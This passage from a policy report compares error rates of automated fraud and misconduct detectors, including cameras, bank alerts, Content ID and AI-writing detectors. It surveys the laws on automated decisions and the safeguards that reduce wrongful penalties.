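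Information Age's *AI seatbelt camera wrongly fined 1,842 drivers* describes a similar problem in Queensland. A design fault gave these drivers double demerit points when their passengers were not wearing seat belts. An official who looked only at the photo would have seen a real offence and could not have noticed the wrong penalty.

### Declined card payments

A bank has to score a card payment while the customer waits, so there is rarely time for human review. If the score is above a set threshold, the bank declines the payment or asks the customer to confirm it, often in an app or by text message. A customer who confirms can usually pay within minutes. It takes longer if the bank has an old phone number for her, or if it blocks the card and she has to call.

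The European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority jointly publish figures on successful card fraud, but the figures don't show how many legitimate payments banks declined. Research tests are a partial substitute. In Bourla's test on online payments, 14% of the flags were wrong at the looser of two thresholds.

That figure is probably too low for ordinary card payments, because 3.4% of the payments in the test were fraudulent, compared with 0.173% in the public dataset of European card payments. At the looser threshold, Bourla's detector caught 28% of the fraud and flagged about 0.16% of the honest payments. If it performed equally well on a million payments with the European dataset's fraud rate, it would correctly flag about 490 and wrongly flag about 1,630, so roughly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

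Banks quickly find out whether many fraud flags were correct, because the cardholder knows whether she made the payment. She will probably also report fraud that the software missed, once she sees it on her statement. But if she uses another bank's card after a payment is declined, the first bank may never find out that the payment was legitimate.

### Money-laundering alerts

Banks must also look for customers who are hiding the origin of criminal money. Their software raises an alert when, for instance, someone makes several cash deposits just below the amount the bank must report, or receives large sums and sends them abroad the same day. An analyst then investigates and either closes the alert or reports the customer to the authorities.

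The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, surveyed 19 banks for a 2018 study. In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so about 96% of the alerts led to no report. The institute wanted lighter rules, so it had an interest in showing how much work the existing ones wasted. The figures are also old and may not apply to banks that have since changed their software or started letting AI models close alerts.

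An alert that doesn't lead to a report may still have been correct, because the analyst may have missed something, and a report doesn't prove that a crime occurred. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that European authorities investigated about 10% of the reports they received. The reports that weren't pursued may have concerned innocent people, or the police may have had no time for them. Banks rarely learn the outcome, so they can't tell from their own files how many of the customers they reported were guilty.

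The analyst's check keeps most wrong alerts from affecting a customer, but the remaining mistakes can last for months. In Britain, a bank that suspects a payment can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to make it. The agency has seven working days to refuse. A refusal blocks the payment for another 31 days, and a court can extend this by up to 186 days. Telling the customer about the request can be a crime, so she may not know what she must disprove. Even if the authorities take no action, the bank can close her account.

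### Content moderation and copyright claims

Online platforms use software to find posts that break the law or their own rules, such as threats, nudity or spam. They often remove a post before any employee has seen it. In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals were mistakes. The company was announcing looser rules at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise wrongful removals.

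Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can complain to the platform about a removal. The European Commission says users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions this way since 2024, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Users can also go to an independent dispute body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok cases they closed. However, these cases were few and came from people willing to pursue a dispute outside the platform.

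Copyright enforcement is even more automated. Rights holders such as record companies give YouTube reference files of their music and films, and its Content ID system compares every upload with them. When it finds a match, it makes a claim, which can block the video or pay its advertising income to the rights holder. Content ID processed 2.5 billion claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them, or 0.51%, and won 67% of these disputes. They also won 75% of the appeals they filed after losing a dispute.

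The outcome of a copyright dispute on YouTube doesn't prove whether the claim was right. The rights holder that made the claim, not YouTube, reviews the dispute, and the uploader wins automatically if the rights holder doesn't reply within 30 days. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* cites a study of 29 disputed claims in which rights holders released eight and let the other 21 expire.

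An uploader who loses a dispute can appeal, and the rights holder then has seven days to drop the claim or file a formal request to remove the video. A removal can bring a copyright strike against the uploader's channel, so uploaders may give up even if they are right. YouTube reports that uploaders appealed only 6% of the disputes they lost in the second half of 2023.

Some of the 99.5% of claims that nobody disputes are also wrong. In *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) measured Content ID's error rate by uploading music whose copyright status they knew. The system was generally good at recognising the music, but it flagged nearly half of the uploads that it should have left alone. The paper is a preliminary draft, so the results may change, and the false-positive rate for these test uploads can't be extended to everything on YouTube.

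Many of the mistakes came from incomplete or unverified information about who owned the rights. YouTube doesn't ask rights holders when a copyright expires, for example, so Content ID can correctly identify an old composition and still make a claim for a company whose copyright has expired. A single bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. In one case, a news channel submitted Mars rover footage that NASA had released for anyone to use, and Content ID then made claims against other channels that showed it, including NASA's own.

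People don't necessarily make better copyright claims than YouTube's software. In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of rights holders' manual claims, compared with 0.54% of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. But manual claims probably involve harder cases that the software did not match, such as a short clip in a review.

### Detectors of AI-written student work

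An AI-writing detector estimates how closely an essay resembles text that language models produce. The best-known evidence against these tools is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), in which Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they flagged very few essays by American schoolchildren. People writing in a second language tend to choose more common words, which makes their text more predictable, as a language model's text often is.

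Newer detectors can be much better. In a 2025 working paper, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that the best commercial detector they tested wrongly flagged almost no medium-length or long texts, while an open-source detector did badly on the same material. A university can't rely on an average error rate for "AI detectors" and has to test its own tool on texts like those its students write.

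Even a rare mistake affects many students if a university checks every essay. In August 2023, Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI-writing detector, noting that its students had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before. At the 1% false-positive rate Turnitin claimed, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them.

Australian Catholic University accused students of misconduct on the basis of flags from Turnitin's AI detector. ABC News in Australia reported in October 2025 that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university disputed the total but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. It stopped using the detector in March 2025.

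Lecturers and officials did handle these cases, but the university sometimes asked students for their notes and internet search histories to prove that they had written the work. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. Meanwhile, her transcript listed her results as withheld, and she believed this had lost her a job. Her essay couldn't show whether she had written it, because a language model could have produced the same words.

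### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The table gives one or two figures for each system. The last two columns describe the usual case.

| System | Error or reversal figure | Who checks before the penalty | Time to undo a mistake | How the truth becomes known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and seat-belt cameras | 96% of flags led to no fine (Queensland, 2024); 60% of challenged fines withdrawn (Western Australia) | Contractor's staff, then officials (Queensland) | Weeks or longer, through a review or in court | Anyone can inspect the photo |
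| Speed cameras | About 0.04% of activations wrong (England, 2021–2025) | Police staff | Weeks, or years if nobody notices the fault | Photos, plus records of the speed limit |
| Card payments | 14% of flags wrong (research test) | Usually nobody | Minutes | The cardholder confirms the payment |
| Money-laundering alerts | 96% of alerts led to no report (19 US banks, 2017) | A bank analyst | Days to months | Often never |
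| Platform moderation | 30% of challenged decisions reversed (EU, from 2024) | Often nobody | Days or weeks | Someone compares the post with the rules |
| Copyright matching | 67% of disputes won by the uploader (YouTube, 2025) | Usually nobody | Up to 30 days for a dispute, then 7 for an appeal | Licences and ownership records |
| AI-writing detectors | 61% of human-written essays flagged (non-native writers, 2023 test) | A lecturer or misconduct panel | Weeks or months | Drafts and interviews, sometimes never |

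The table's 96% for traffic cameras and 61% for writing detectors measure different things, so they do not show which is more accurate. The 96% is the share of camera flags that were wrong, which is high because few drivers are breaking the law when they pass a camera. The 61% is the share of innocent essays that were flagged. The comparable figure for Queensland's cameras is about 1.2%, if every assessment that ended without a fine concerned someone who had done nothing wrong.

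Content ID's apparent error rate also depends on the denominator. Uploaders won 67% of their disputes in 2025, but these 8.7 million successful disputes were only 0.35% of all claims. The 67% covers only uploaders who were confident enough to object, while the 0.35% counts every undisputed claim as correct. The true share of wrong claims is probably higher than 0.35%, but neither figure shows by how much.

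It also matters at what stage the errors were counted. Queensland's reviewers rejected the incorrect camera flags before drivers heard about them, and bank analysts did the same with most money-laundering alerts, but the 2,043 drivers in Western Australia had already been fined. A system with human review can therefore harm fewer people than a more accurate system without it, even if nearly all of its flags are wrong.

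### What makes benefit fraud harder to judge

Holding a phone while driving is illegal whatever the driver's reason, and a camera's photo shows whether she was holding one. But benefit fraud depends on the claimant's intention, which an official has to infer from her answers. A wrong figure on a form looks the same whether she lied or misunderstood the question.

This difference means that human review of benefit cases takes far more staff time. If a reviewer needs ten seconds to reject a photo of a driver with empty hands, reviewing 2.7 million photos would take 7,500 hours, or about a year's work for five people. At 30 minutes a case, reviewing the same number of benefit flags would take 1.35 million hours, or a year's work for more than 840 people. Queensland can use software whose flags lead to no fine 96% of the time because people can reject a wrong flag in seconds. A benefits agency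 needs much more accurate flags before it can check them all properly.

The systems also differ in what happens to the accused person during a dispute. According to YouTube's *Check the status of your claims*, the company doesn't enforce a disputed claim until the rights holder has reviewed it. Arnórsson and colleagues add that YouTube holds the video's advertising income during the dispute and then pays it to whoever wins. By contrast, HMRC stopped child benefit first, and some eligible families waited at least two months for their money.

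In some of these systems, the accuser also has more to lose from a mistake. If a Victorian driver contests a fine in court, the police bear the cost and risk of the case. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office considers this an incentive to get the decision right. Michigan's unemployment agency and Robodebt left the accused to disprove the claim.

Bank account freezes and accusations that students used AI to write essays resemble benefit fraud enforcement more closely than traffic fines do, because the bank has to infer where money came from and the university has to infer who wrote an essay, usually without a record of the event. An innocent customer or student may therefore need months to clear their name, even when the institution has followed its procedure and a person has assessed the case.

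## What does the law require before an automated accusation takes effect?

In most countries, people wrongly accused of fraud by software can challenge the decision after it has cost them money. Fewer laws protect them beforehand. In the European Union and Britain, that protection depends mainly on whether a human took part in the decision. In the United States, it depends on whether the claimant received notice and a chance to respond and, for some record matches, on whether the agency verified the result.

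### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping a benefit or imposing a fraud penalty would normally have such effects. The article covers decisions made by fixed rules as well as by machine learning, so an agency could not avoid it by using software as simple as Michigan's.

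There are three exceptions. A solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if an EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need such a law. The GDPR's explanatory recitals list preventing fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which a law may allow these decisions.

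A government can legalise an automated penalty by passing a statute. The EU's Court of Justice said in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that the statute must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the decision. The statute must also oblige the agency to minimise the risk of errors. But Article 22 of the GDPR does not require the human intervention to come before the penalty, so an agency could stop a payment first and offer a review afterwards.

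Some national laws require more. Germany's tax code lets tax offices issue assessments automatically, but officials must examine the cases that the risk software flags and fully check a random sample of the others.

### When a score counts as a decision

Lawyers usually call the *Land Hessen* judgment SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her her score and outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

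If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have had to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also ruled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

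A company that sells fraud scores could fall under the same rule if its clients almost always act on them. It is less clear how far the judgment applies to a flag that one department of an agency sends to another, because the Court relied partly on the legal gap that arises when three separate parties are involved. An agency that uses its own software cannot claim that someone else holds the explanation for a flag.

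In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice defined what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company could tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If it claimed that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

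For a benefit claimant, such an explanation could be that the software would not have flagged her if her reported wages had been €200 lower. She would then know to check the wage record.

### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the new wording would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, then moved back towards the existing text. By March 2026, a draft compromise had dropped the change to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

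A later draft, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), restated the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions but loosened the contract exception. A company could automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would matter to a bank that screens loan applicants for fraud, but would make little difference to a benefits agency, which has no contract with its claimants.

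The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament must agree its own position before negotiations between the two can begin, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Parliament's draft report from June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The existing Article 22 remains in force until the two sides reach a deal.

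### The Dutch SyRI judgment

A court can also stop a fraud-detection system without deciding whether its decisions are solely automated. The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to search for welfare fraud in data from tax offices, benefit agencies, municipalities and other bodies. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), an organisation called the Information Bureau replaced names with codes and compared the combined data with a risk model. It then restored the identities of people flagged as suspicious and sent their data to the welfare ministry, which investigated further before issuing risk reports to the participating agencies. One suggested sign of hidden wealth was having several garages and having owned several vehicles.

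In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had kept the risk model and the algorithm secret, even from the court. The legislation allowed SyRI to use 17 broad categories of data and did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had flagged them. The court also saw a risk of discrimination, because the government had used the system only in poor neighbourhoods.

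The claimants argued that a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22. The court accepted that a report significantly affected the person but did not decide whether Article 22 applied.

The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. But the judgment covers only the SyRI legislation, and van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think a more transparent system might survive a similar challenge. The court did not decide what share of flags could acceptably be wrong, so a government could publish its risk model and still accuse mostly innocent people without breaching this ruling.

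### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires suppliers of systems it classifies as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them, override their output and remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. High-risk systems include AI that public authorities use to assess whether someone qualifies for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

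The Act's exception for detecting financial fraud applies only to a separate entry on the list, which covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. A bank's card-fraud detector is therefore not high-risk under that entry, but the exception does not cover a welfare agency's fraud model.

The Act exempts some systems that carry out only preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, which means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics or behaviour. Most models that score individual claimants for fraud would probably count as profiling and so not qualify for the exemption, even if they only select claims for staff to investigate.

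Someone affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output will have a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right applies even when an official made the final decision. But the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Michigan's fixed rules and Robodebt's averaging formula would probably have fallen outside that definition, so this right would not have helped the people who were accused.

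These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to benefit systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. It adopted the amendment on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance.

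### Britain's new rule

Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it, and the new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions about people solely by automation in most circumstances. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. As in the EU, the law does not expressly require organisations to provide these opportunities before a decision takes effect.

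Stricter limits still apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An organisation needs either the person's explicit consent, or both a contractual or legal basis and a reason of substantial public interest. The law would therefore restrict software that stopped disability benefits based on claimants' medical details more tightly than software that compared wages.

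Since 1998, the Social Security Act has allowed a computer to make benefit decisions if one of the minister's officials is responsible for operating it. DWP's promise that its staff will always make the decision is therefore largely policy, which a later government could change.

The 2025 Act defines a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, says a reviewer must have the authority and competence to go against the software's recommendation, and must weigh it alongside all the available data and other relevant factors. The guidance warns that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely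 assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

HMRC's suspensions of child benefit would be hard to judge under this test. Staff made each suspension, but had little to consider besides the travel match. HMRC could argue that staff were able to stop an obvious mistake. No court has decided the question, and the suspensions took place before the new rules came into force.

### Notice and a hearing in the United States

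The US Constitution forbids the federal government and the states from taking someone's property without due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a welfare recipient must receive notice of the reasons and a hearing before the state ends her payments. It reasoned that someone who depends on welfare may have nothing to live on while she waits for an appeal.

The Court limited this protection in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which allowed the government to stop a man's disability benefits before holding a full hearing. Under the *Eldridge* test, judges consider how much the claimant stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong result, how much another safeguard would help, and what it would cost the government.

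Under this test, error rates help determine what procedures the Constitution requires. In *Eldridge*, the parties' figures for the reversal rate ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted. The Court treated such figures as relevant but not decisive. An agency that measures its errors properly would give judges better evidence. If a second, independent check would clear nine in ten of the people wrongly flagged, as in the earlier example, that is a strong argument for requiring it.

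The law sometimes requires more than mailing a notice. In *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), Arkansas sold a man's house over unpaid taxes even though the post office had returned the state's letters unclaimed. The Supreme Court ruled that a state that learns its notice has failed must take further reasonable steps, if any are practicable, before selling the property. Michigan's unemployment agency took no such steps when its letters came back.

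Claimants challenged the agency's procedure in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, and in 2019 a federal appeals court let them pursue their due process claim against officials involved in running the system. It held that the right to notice and a chance to be heard before losing benefits was clearly established, so the officials could not claim immunity at that stage. The court had to assume the claimants' allegations were true, so it did not decide whether any official was liable. The district court later refused to let the five claimants sue on behalf of everyone affected.

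In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled on two further obstacles to compensation for people who had already lost money. Claimants had to give notice of a lawsuit within six months, and the agency argued that this period began when it issued its fraud findings. In 2019, the court ruled that the period began only when the agency took the money, for instance by seizing a tax refund. This helped people who had learned of the accusation only then. In 2022, the court held by four votes to three that the claimants could seek damages directly under the state constitution.

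### Checking a match before acting on it

A US statute deals more directly with mistakes in record matching. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 covers certain matches that use federal records to check eligibility for federal benefits or to recover payments. An agency may not stop or reduce a benefit, or take other adverse action, because of such a match until it has done three things:

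- It must independently verify the information.
- It must send the person a notice that states its findings and tells her how to contest them.
- It must wait until the programme's deadline for a reply has passed, or 30 days if the programme has none.

When income is at issue, the law requires the agency to verify the amount, whether the person actually had access to it, and the period in which she had it. An annual wage total divided into equal parts would fail the last requirement because it doesn't show when she earned the money. An official who checked the arithmetic but didn't obtain the actual pay dates would not satisfy the law either.

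However, the Act has several exceptions. An agency's data integrity board, an internal committee of senior officials, can waive independent verification if the data cover only who received a federal benefit and how much, and the board is highly confident that they are accurate. An agency can act sooner if waiting could threaten public health or safety. Some tax matches are exempt, as are law-enforcement matches in existing investigations of named people. Congress later excluded matches that the US health department runs to find potential fraud, waste and abuse, which removed the Act's protection from much of Medicare and Medicaid.

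The Act also doesn't cover comparisons that use only a state's own records, because no federal records are involved. Michigan appears to have made this kind of comparison when it checked benefit claims against wages reported to the state. Claimants there had to rely on the Constitution, which guarantees notice and a hearing but has no rule as precise as the Act's for checking a wage record.

### Australia after Robodebt

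Robodebt was unlawful because it relied on insufficient evidence. In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that averaged tax data could not by themselves establish that Deanna Amato owed a debt. The same objection would have applied if an official had done the calculation by hand, as staff did in 2015.

Under Australian law, it can also be unclear whether an automated letter is a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a man received a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum. A majority of the Federal Court ruled that the letter did not bind the tax office, because no official had made up his mind to cancel the interest. Social security law avoids this problem by treating a computer's decision as the responsible official's own, but that alone does not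 require anyone to check it.

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor it. The government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle, and consulted on a framework between November 2024 and January 2025. A general law was therefore still at the consultation stage a year and a half after the inquiry reported.

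Parliament passed a narrower reform in 2024. From 10 December 2026, government agencies and many businesses must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs and the kinds of personal information the programs use. The rule covers programs that substantially assist a human decision as well as those that decide alone. A claimant will be able to learn that an agency uses such software, but the rule does not require the agency to check her case before sending her a debt notice.

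### A reviewer in name only

If a law applies only to solely automated decisions, an agency can have someone approve each flag and then argue that a person made the decision. Earlier evidence showed that such a reviewer may contribute little, especially if she sees only the information the software used. The US matching law is harder to avoid this way because it requires verification whether a person or a computer acts on the match.

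Courts and regulators can examine how much influence the reviewer actually had. SCHUFA supports this, since it did not matter that the lender formally made the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal went further in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied.

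This kind of scrutiny depends on evidence of what happened in practice. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the SCHUFA ruling rested on a factual finding about how heavily banks relied on the score. A claimant would struggle to prove such a fact, because she sees only her own case. But the GDPR requires the organisation to show that it complies with the law's principles, and a regulator can demand its records.

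A high rate of agreement with the software doesn't prove that review is nominal, because the flags may be accurate. A regulator could compare that rate with an audit of the same flags. If reviewers approved 95% of them and the audit found that 69% were wrong, the agency could hardly claim that its staff had assessed each case. If the agency has never audited its flags, the regulator would have to reconstruct the reviews from case files, including what evidence each reviewer opened and how long they spent on it.

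## Which safeguards reduce wrongful penalties?

The safeguards that could protect people from wrongful penalties start well before the software flags anyone. By the time a regulator reconstructs old case files, the people penalized have already lost their money.

### Before the agency contacts anyone

Testing the data can prevent flags caused by missing, outdated or misfiled records. Staff trace a sample of records back to their origin, then check how recent the data is and whom it leaves out. In Texas, SAVE wrongly flagged 506 citizens because it did not yet hold their passport data. Such a test would have given officials a reason to wait.

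Waiting for records is harder when payments are due. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) begins processing returns in January, but pension funds and casinos have until 31 March to report what they paid out. In 2024, the IRS did not yet have these reports for about three-quarters of the returns that declared such income, according to *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity* (2026) by TIGTA, the Treasury's tax inspectorate. The IRS estimates that an earlier deadline could protect another $944 million over ten years. Sometimes agencies can't get access to records that already exist. A Treasury official told Congress that Do Not Pay, a federal service for checking payees, lacks access to key databases that could confirm a person's identity or death, according to FedScoop's *Government needs more agency buy-in to fight fraud with tech, officials say*.

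Checking a flag against a second source catches mistakes that appear only in the first file. In the example of one million claims, this clears 90% of the wrong flags, but real second sources have cleared far fewer. The IRS filters tax returns for identity theft and generally holds the refund on any return it selects. It selected about 7.5 million returns over 2024 and 2025, and cleared 955,000 of them using other data, without writing to the taxpayer. About 52% of the returns selected in 2024 were legitimate. If the share was similar in 2025, the IRS cleared about a quarter of the legitimate returns this way. In the pilot, HMRC's payroll check cleared a similar share, 27% of the wrong matches.

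Checking another file takes little work once an agency has access to it, but the check also clears some fraudulent cases, 900 in the example. Identity thieves may pass more easily than other fraudsters because the stolen details belong to a real person with real records.

A higher threshold prevents flags that are too weak to justify the next step, but it also misses more fraud. California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits, had set its threshold for manual checks very low. *The 2022-23 Budget* (2022), from the state legislature's advisers at the Legislative Analyst's Office, reports that EDD sent about 40% of applications to staff, who found one fraud for every 500 claims they flagged for closer review. At that rate, such a check is worthwhile only if delaying an innocent person's claim is less than about one five-hundredth as bad as missing a fraud.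 During the pandemic, these delays lasted at least three weeks and often several months.

### Notice and time to answer

A notice that gives the reason for a flag lets people correct errors that the agency can't see in its own files. In California, a contractor scored nearly 10 million pandemic unemployment claims for signs of fraud. Without advance notice, the state's Employment Development Department stopped payment on the 1.1 million claims it considered suspicious, and at least 600,000 of these (55%) turned out to be legitimate. The Legislative Analyst's Office told lawmakers that those workers got their benefits back only after weeks of missed payments.

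The main cost of giving notice is paying staff to handle the replies. The IRS sent 6.5 million letters in 2024 and 2025 asking taxpayers to prove their identity. Many recipients found the letters confusing and telephoned, but staff answered only 27% of 1.9 million calls in the 2025 filing season, according to the *Review of the 2025 Filing Season* (2025) by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the IRS's independent ombudsman. CPA Practice Advisor's *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season* (2026) reports that a year later they answered 19% of 2.4 million. About 1.5 million letters were still unanswered at the end of the 2025 season, according to the accountants' association NYSSCPA. Some of the people who did not reply were probably identity thieves, but others may have been taxpayers who could not get through by phone.

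If the agency waits for an answer before it acts, an innocent claimant who replies in time loses nothing, but fraudulent claims collect money for a few more weeks. How many people this protects depends on how many respond, and California's figures give a rough indication. *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*, in Pacific Coast Business Times, reports that by mid-February 2021 about 409,000 of the 1.1 million had verified their identity, 454,000 had never opened the email and 71,000 had given up or failed. Since at least 600,000 claims were legitimate, no more than 68% of the legitimate claimants had verified their identity by then.

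The rate could be higher or lower elsewhere. These claimants had already lost their payments, which gave them a stronger reason to respond than a warning would. But some had used up their benefits before the suspension, as the Legislative Analyst's Office points out, and had little reason to log in.

### Comparing the designs

The table compares four designs using the example of one million claims, 10,000 of them fraudulent. The response rates of 80% and 50% are assumed shares of innocent people who answer the notice and are cleared. The last column counts a missed fraud as 1 and a wrongful stop as 4.

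| Design | Frauds stopped | Innocent people penalised | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action on any flag | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Immediate suspension | 9,000 | 19,800 | 80,200 |
| Second source first | 8,100 | 1,980 | 9,820 |
| Notice first, 80% cleared | 9,000 | 3,960 | 16,840 |
| Notice first, 50% cleared | 9,000 | 9,900 | 40,600 |
| Second source, then notice, 80% cleared | 8,100 | 396 | 3,484 |
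| Second source, then notice, 50% cleared | 8,100 | 990 | 5,860 |

Notice alone does more harm than ignoring the flags, even when 80% of innocent people respond. It would break even at a response rate of about 89%. A second source alone is only slightly better than ignoring the flags. Using both works well at either response rate, and the agency writes to only 1,980 innocent people instead of 19,800.

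This result depends heavily on the quality of the second source. If it cleared only a quarter of the wrong flags, as the IRS and HMRC checks did, 14,850 innocent people would receive a notice. If 80% of them responded, the other 2,970 would still lose their payments, and the total harm would be 13,780. With such a weak second source, the agency would need another safeguard to justify stopping payments.

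### Reversible steps, review and repayment

An agency can ask a question before it holds a payment, and hold a payment before it demands payment of a debt or closes a claim. This order keeps early mistakes from becoming permanent, although it gives a real fraudster more time. The IRS holds a flagged refund and, once the taxpayer proves her identity, processes the return in an average of 13 days. TIGTA did not measure how long taxpayers take to prove their identity. California told workers whose accounts it had suspended that it would permanently close the accounts of anyone who did not complete verification. In July 2021, it began paying people while they waited for an eligibility interview instead of withholding their money.

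Even a temporary hold on a payment can do permanent damage if the recipient's rent is due before the money arrives. The agency should therefore judge any action by how it would affect someone with no savings.

Human review takes the least time after simpler checks have removed the easy cases. With the weak second source and an 80% response to the notice, 11,070 cases remain, of which 8,100 are fraudulent. At 30 minutes each, they take about 5,500 hours to review, compared with 14,400 for all the original flags. Reviewers who clear half of the innocent cases and a tenth of the fraudulent ones would leave 1,485 innocent people penalised and stop 7,290 frauds. Even this mediocre review would reduce total harm to 8,650, below the 10,000 from doing nothing. To review cases well, reviewers need new evidence and the authority to reject a flag.

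Manual review can delay payments when an agency sends it more claims than staff can handle. Staff at California's Employment Development Department could process about 2,000 claims a day by hand, but in the early summer of 2020 they were being sent 24,000 a day. Payments were late for roughly 5 million workers during the pandemic, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), although the checks were only one cause.

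Reviewing only contested cases would save more time, but it would miss the innocent people who never saw the notice. A reviewer should therefore also check uncontested cases before the agency imposes a large debt or makes a fraud finding.

An appeal can correct mistakes that the other safeguards miss. Few people use a difficult appeals process, so claimants should be able to start an appeal by phone, and the agency should have to show its evidence before they look for theirs. The California State Auditor found that when EDD had Bank of America freeze 344,000 benefit accounts, it had no plan for helping the legitimate claimants affected. Easier appeals take staff time and let some guilty people win, as may have happened when HMRC accepted confirmations by telephone. Nobody seems to have tested how much a simpler procedure alone reduces wrongful penalties.

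Automatic repayment shortens the harm from a wrong decision but doesn't prevent the decision. HMRC restored 5,327 child benefit payments without waiting for the parents to ask. When a successful appeal reveals a faulty rule or file, the agency should find everyone else the fault affected, because most of them will not have appealed. This will repay some people who were guilty, as Michigan's review probably did.

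### Controls on the whole system

Even when every safeguard for individual cases works as planned, the system can wrongly flag far too many people. A trial without penalties can reveal this before anyone loses money. During the trial, the agency keeps paying everyone while investigators audit a sample of the flags. Fraud continues in the meantime. The result also holds only if the agency later uses the same data, checks and staff, which HMRC did not do.

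A cap on new cases limits the harm from any problem the trial did not reveal. Suppose that 69% of flags are wrong, the agency suspends payment immediately, and the first results arrive after four weeks. With a cap of 100 cases a week, about 275 innocent people will have lost payments by then. At 5,000 a week, roughly the peak of HMRC's first rollout, the number would be 13,750. HMRC now raises its cap in stages. A low cap delays the savings, but only by weeks if the results are good.

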